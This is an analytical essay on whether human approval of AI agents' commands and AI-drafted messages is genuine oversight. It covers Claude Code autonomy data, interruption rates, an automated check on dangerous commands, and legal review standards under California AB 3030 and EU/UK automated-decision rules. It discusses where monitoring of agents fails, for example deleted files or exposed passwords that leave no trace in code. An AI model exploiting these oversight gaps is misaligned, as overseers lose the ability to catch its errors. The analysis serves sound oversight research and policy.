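Someone who approves every command may still be watching what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) argues this from Claude Code usage data. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

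Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would make a high approval rate much less worrying. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The intervention rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still don't intervene in 91 out of 100 turns.

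Interruptions could also rise without any increase in attention. Someone who has switched off the prompts can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt instead. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

Not every interruption is a correction, so counting interruptions has the same weakness as counting edits. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

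*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. These users were far more critical than a 97% approval rate would suggest.

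Users' objections didn't reliably keep faults out. Users objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they and the agent wrote it together. Yet the mostly agent-written code introduced 0.47 likely security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a developer can ask the agent several times to fix a broken feature and still miss a security flaw in working code.

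Anthropic's trial doesn't rule out this kind of oversight, because the dangerous command never ran and a tester who missed the prompt had no chance to notice the consequences and step in. A fairer test would plant a simulated harmful action in a session without prompts and record whether the user intervened in time.

Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. One kind was enough to be counted, so most weren't necessarily careless about everything. Developers may also save their attention for the finished code, but some effects could escape both checks, because an agent can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

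### From commands to messages

Approving commands and approving messages both involve many small decisions, nearly all of which should be yes. Someone reviewing her sixtieth draft of the day may well read less closely than she did on her first, as the testers seem to have done. The exact detection rates don't carry over, because messages are easier to check than commands in some ways and harder in others.

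Drafted messages are easier to understand than commands. Even a developer may not understand a command that uses an unfamiliar tool, but anyone can understand "the plumber will come on Tuesday". People also seem to take special care over what others will see. Of Yan's seven unwanted actions, participants who decided on everything were least willing to approve a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which only 7 of 34 allowed. However, they were judging whether to post at all, not whether the wording was right.

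Approving a message also differs from approving a command because the message is in the user's own voice. A developer who allows a command without reading it may be satisfied if the program works, since it is mostly the effect that matters. A manager who sends Dana an apology without reading it has still apologised. Dana will take the words as the manager's own and may care whether they are sincere.

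Faults are often harder to find in messages than in commands. A reviewer, human or automated, can recognise many destructive commands from what they do, but can't tell that "Tuesday" is the wrong day without seeing the calendar. A cheerful greeting may be a mistake only because the recipient has just lost her job. An automated check can't catch these errors unless it has the same information as the sender, so its 89% on clearly dangerous commands is a poor guide to how it would do on messages.

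The same difficulty affects oversight by monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. It notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. People reviewing a drafted message also can't run it, as they could run code, to see whether it fails.

Developers can also undo many mistakes. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed relies on backups and saved versions of the code to recover from unwanted changes. A sent message can rarely be taken back, and Anthropic's February study uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Watching an agent work and interrupting when needed is effective for a long task made of reversible steps. Sending an email is a single step, with no chance to intervene afterward, so review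 before sending has to catch more of the errors.

This difference will matter more as the automated check spreads beyond programming. In an October update to its announcement, Anthropic said the check would become the default in most Claude apps, replacing requests to approve each action. It also said the published safety data were specifically for Claude Code. Those data are good evidence that the check stops more dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts do, but they don't measure how often it would stop an email that gives the wrong day.

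## Laws that depend on whether a person really reviewed the text

Clinics and employers sometimes have a legal reason to claim that a person reviewed what software wrote. In California, a clinic must tell patients when AI generated a message about their health, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. In the UK and the EU, special rules apply to important decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. If anyone disputes a claim of human review, the organisation may have little evidence beyond a log of drafts, clicks and times.

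### What California's AB 3030 requires

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since January 2025, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to contact a human. In a letter or email, the statement about AI must appear prominently at the beginning. These requirements do not apply to a message "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters also need no notice.

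California's law has no specific penalties, according to Mondaq's *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*. Two state medical boards deal with violations by physicians, while clinics and health facilities face the usual enforcement rules for their licences. In December 2024, Morgan Lewis' *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* reported that the boards expected to create a way to submit complaints on their websites. But patients will rarely know when to complain, because a message without a notice looks the same whether a doctor wrote it, a doctor reviewed an AI draft, or nobody read the AI draft.

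The law doesn't define "read" or "reviewed". It sets no minimum review time and doesn't require providers to change the draft or clinics to keep a record. It also doesn't say that the review must happen before the message is sent, although that is the interpretation in both law-firm summaries. Since legislators used both words, "reviewed" presumably means more than "read", but the law doesn't specify how much more.

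A clinic could still keep useful records. The sender's name would show whether a licensed provider handled the message. The time between the draft appearing and the message going out can rule out a full reading if it is too short. A list of the test results and prescriptions the provider opened would be better evidence of a review, because checking a dose usually means looking it up. Utilisation rates don't help, since a doctor can click "start with draft" before reading the draft. A ticked "I have reviewed this message" box is weak evidence, because people can tick it without reading anything.

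### A clinic that claims the exemption 1,000 times

Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI drafts in a month, 950 of them unchanged. It puts no notice on any of them and claims that licensed staff read and reviewed them all. The 950 figure alone neither supports nor disproves this claim.

An inspector would learn more from other parts of the log. Suppose 300 of the messages were about appointments and bills, and a receptionist sent 40 of the clinical ones. Suppose also that each clinical draft was at least 100 words long, which takes about 25 seconds to read, but doctors and nurses sent 90 of them within five seconds of the draft appearing.

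| Messages | Number | Could the clinic leave out the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| About appointments and bills | 300 | Yes, because the law doesn't cover them |
| Clinical, sent by the receptionist | 40 | No, unless a licensed provider had read them first |
| Clinical, sent by doctors and nurses within five seconds | 90 | No, because nobody could have read them in full |
| Clinical, sent by doctors and nurses after longer | 570 | Only if they did read and review them |

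If no other provider had read those messages, the clinic broke the law at least 130 times. The log can't show whether the remaining 570 complied. The 50 edited messages don't automatically count as reviewed either, because someone can change a greeting in five seconds, and in the experiment with planted errors, physicians often edited a faulty draft without correcting the error.

If an audit found errors in 80 of the 1,000 drafts, at least 30 faulty ones must have gone out unchanged. That wouldn't prove the clinic lost the exemption, because a doctor can read and consider a message but miss the mistake, and the law doesn't require her to be right.

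The clinic could avoid the problem by putting the notice and contact instructions on every clinical message. The notice would be true even on reviewed messages, since AI generated those too. The exemption is useful only to a clinic that prefers not to tell patients about the AI, and such a clinic has a reason to define review loosely.

### When a message is also a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. British organisations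 may now make most such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the person, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and have a human look at it on request.

Most messages aren't decisions in this sense. Telling Dana when the plumber is coming doesn't change her legal rights or have a comparable effect on her life, so these rules don't apply even if the property manager never reads the draft.

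Suppose software scores a job application, recommends rejecting it and drafts the rejection letter. If a manager sends the letter without looking at the application, the software has in effect made the decision. If she reads the application and decides for herself, the decision is hers, even if she sends the letter unread.

The edit log for the letter therefore doesn't show whether the manager considered the decision itself. A manager could rewrite every sentence to sound kinder without considering whether to reject the applicant, or could weigh the application for ten minutes and then send the standard letter unchanged.

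EU rules on automated decisions may still apply to the earlier steps when a human makes the final click. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### What makes involvement meaningful

EU regulators wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review". The 2025 Act puts a similar idea into British law by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone). Ministers can add detail through regulations.

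The same Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A button for rejecting the software's recommendation might well satisfy that wording, even if staff always approved the recommendation without reading it.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance from March on automated decision-making, describes what human involvement requires. A person should assess each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system well enough to question it, and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Organisations should also record how the person was involved.

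These criteria may still change. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September 2026 with the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

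In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers believed their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested it was making some of them. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks to reject each candidate.

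An overall agreement rate could easily hide this. Suppose the software recommends interviewing 20 green candidates and rejecting 30 amber and 50 red ones. The manager reads the green and amber applications carefully and decides to reject five greens and interview ten ambers, but she rejects all the reds without reading their applications. She has overruled the software in 15 of 100 cases, which looks like independent judgement even though nobody reviewed the 50 red applications.

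In its comments on the ICO's draft guidance, EPIC, an American privacy group unrelated to the medical-records company Epic, describes people acting solely on a system's conclusion as a "massive loophole". The loophole is smaller than that in principle, because the ICO does not count rubber-stamping as meaningful involvement. But EPIC's objection is stronger in practice, because an outsider can rarely tell whether someone rubber-stamped a conclusion or considered it and agreed.

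The best-known recent penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, partly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A case in which staff approved every deactivation in two seconds would be harder to decide, and the Uber fine doesn't show where regulators would draw the line.

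### Reading the text and exercising judgement

The exemption in AB 3030 depends on whether a qualified person read and reviewed the text, while the British and European rules depend on whether someone had the power to change a decision and used their own judgement about it. If a nurse in California reads every word of a draft but has no authority to alter the treatment plan in it, her clinic can probably still claim the exemption. A benefits officer in the UK who read every refusal just as carefully, but had no authority to reverse one, wouldn't count as meaningfully involved.

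California may move closer to the European approach. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes AB 1979, a bill on software that informs clinical decisions, which was still pending that August. The bill would require clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals who use such software can still exercise "independent professional judgment". It would not require proof that they had exercised that judgment on a particular message. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, and its opponents included Epic, whose software drafts many hospitals' replies.

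British public bodies may have a further duty even when an official is meaningfully involved. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an authority relying heavily on AI must make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. This argument is one lawyer's extension of a 1970s judgment about a school dispute, and courts intervene only when an authority's inquiries were so limited as to be irrational. If judges accepted it, authorities would have a legal reason to find out how often their software is wrong, a figure needed to interpret an agreement rate.

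### Agreement as a warning sign

The ICO wants organisations to monitor how often reviewers agree with the software. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, ICO guidance that predates the 2025 Act, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers are "routinely agreeing" with a system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Frequent agreement alone doesn't make decisions solely automated, but it is a reason to ask for evidence of assessment.

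This is a sensible use of the figure, because agreement rates are easy to collect and can help identify which reviewers to check. How well they do this depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewers, of whom 80 are careful and catch 90% of errors, and 20 approve everything unread. Each handles 100 recommendations a month and overrules the software only to correct an error. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, practically every careful reviewer will overrule the software at least once, so a list of people who agreed every time will contain just the 20 careless ones.

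If one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, about 32 of the careful reviewers will also agree every time. The list then has 52 names, most of them people who did their job. The organisation should still look into all 52, but it would be unfair to discipline anyone based on the list alone.

Treating unchanged drafts as proof of failed review would also change how people behave. To avoid looking bad to inspectors, a clinic's managers may set a target for edits or have the software block sending until the user has changed something. A busy nurse can meet either requirement by replacing "Hi" with "Hello". That edit lowers the sent-as-is rate without raising the detection rate, and it leaves the nurse slightly less time to read the next draft.

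Token changes do more harm when they affect decisions. A recruiter who has to disagree with the software in 5% of cases could reach the target by denying interviews to a few suitable candidates chosen at random.

The ICO's audit advice offers some protection against token edits, because it asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log reviewers' reasons for overruling the system. Caseload is hard to disguise. A manager with 500 applications and two hours has about 14 seconds for each, however often she agrees with the system. Written reasons are harder to fake than a new greeting, though someone who lets software write the letter could let it write the reason too. A test with planted errors is even harder to pass with token edits.
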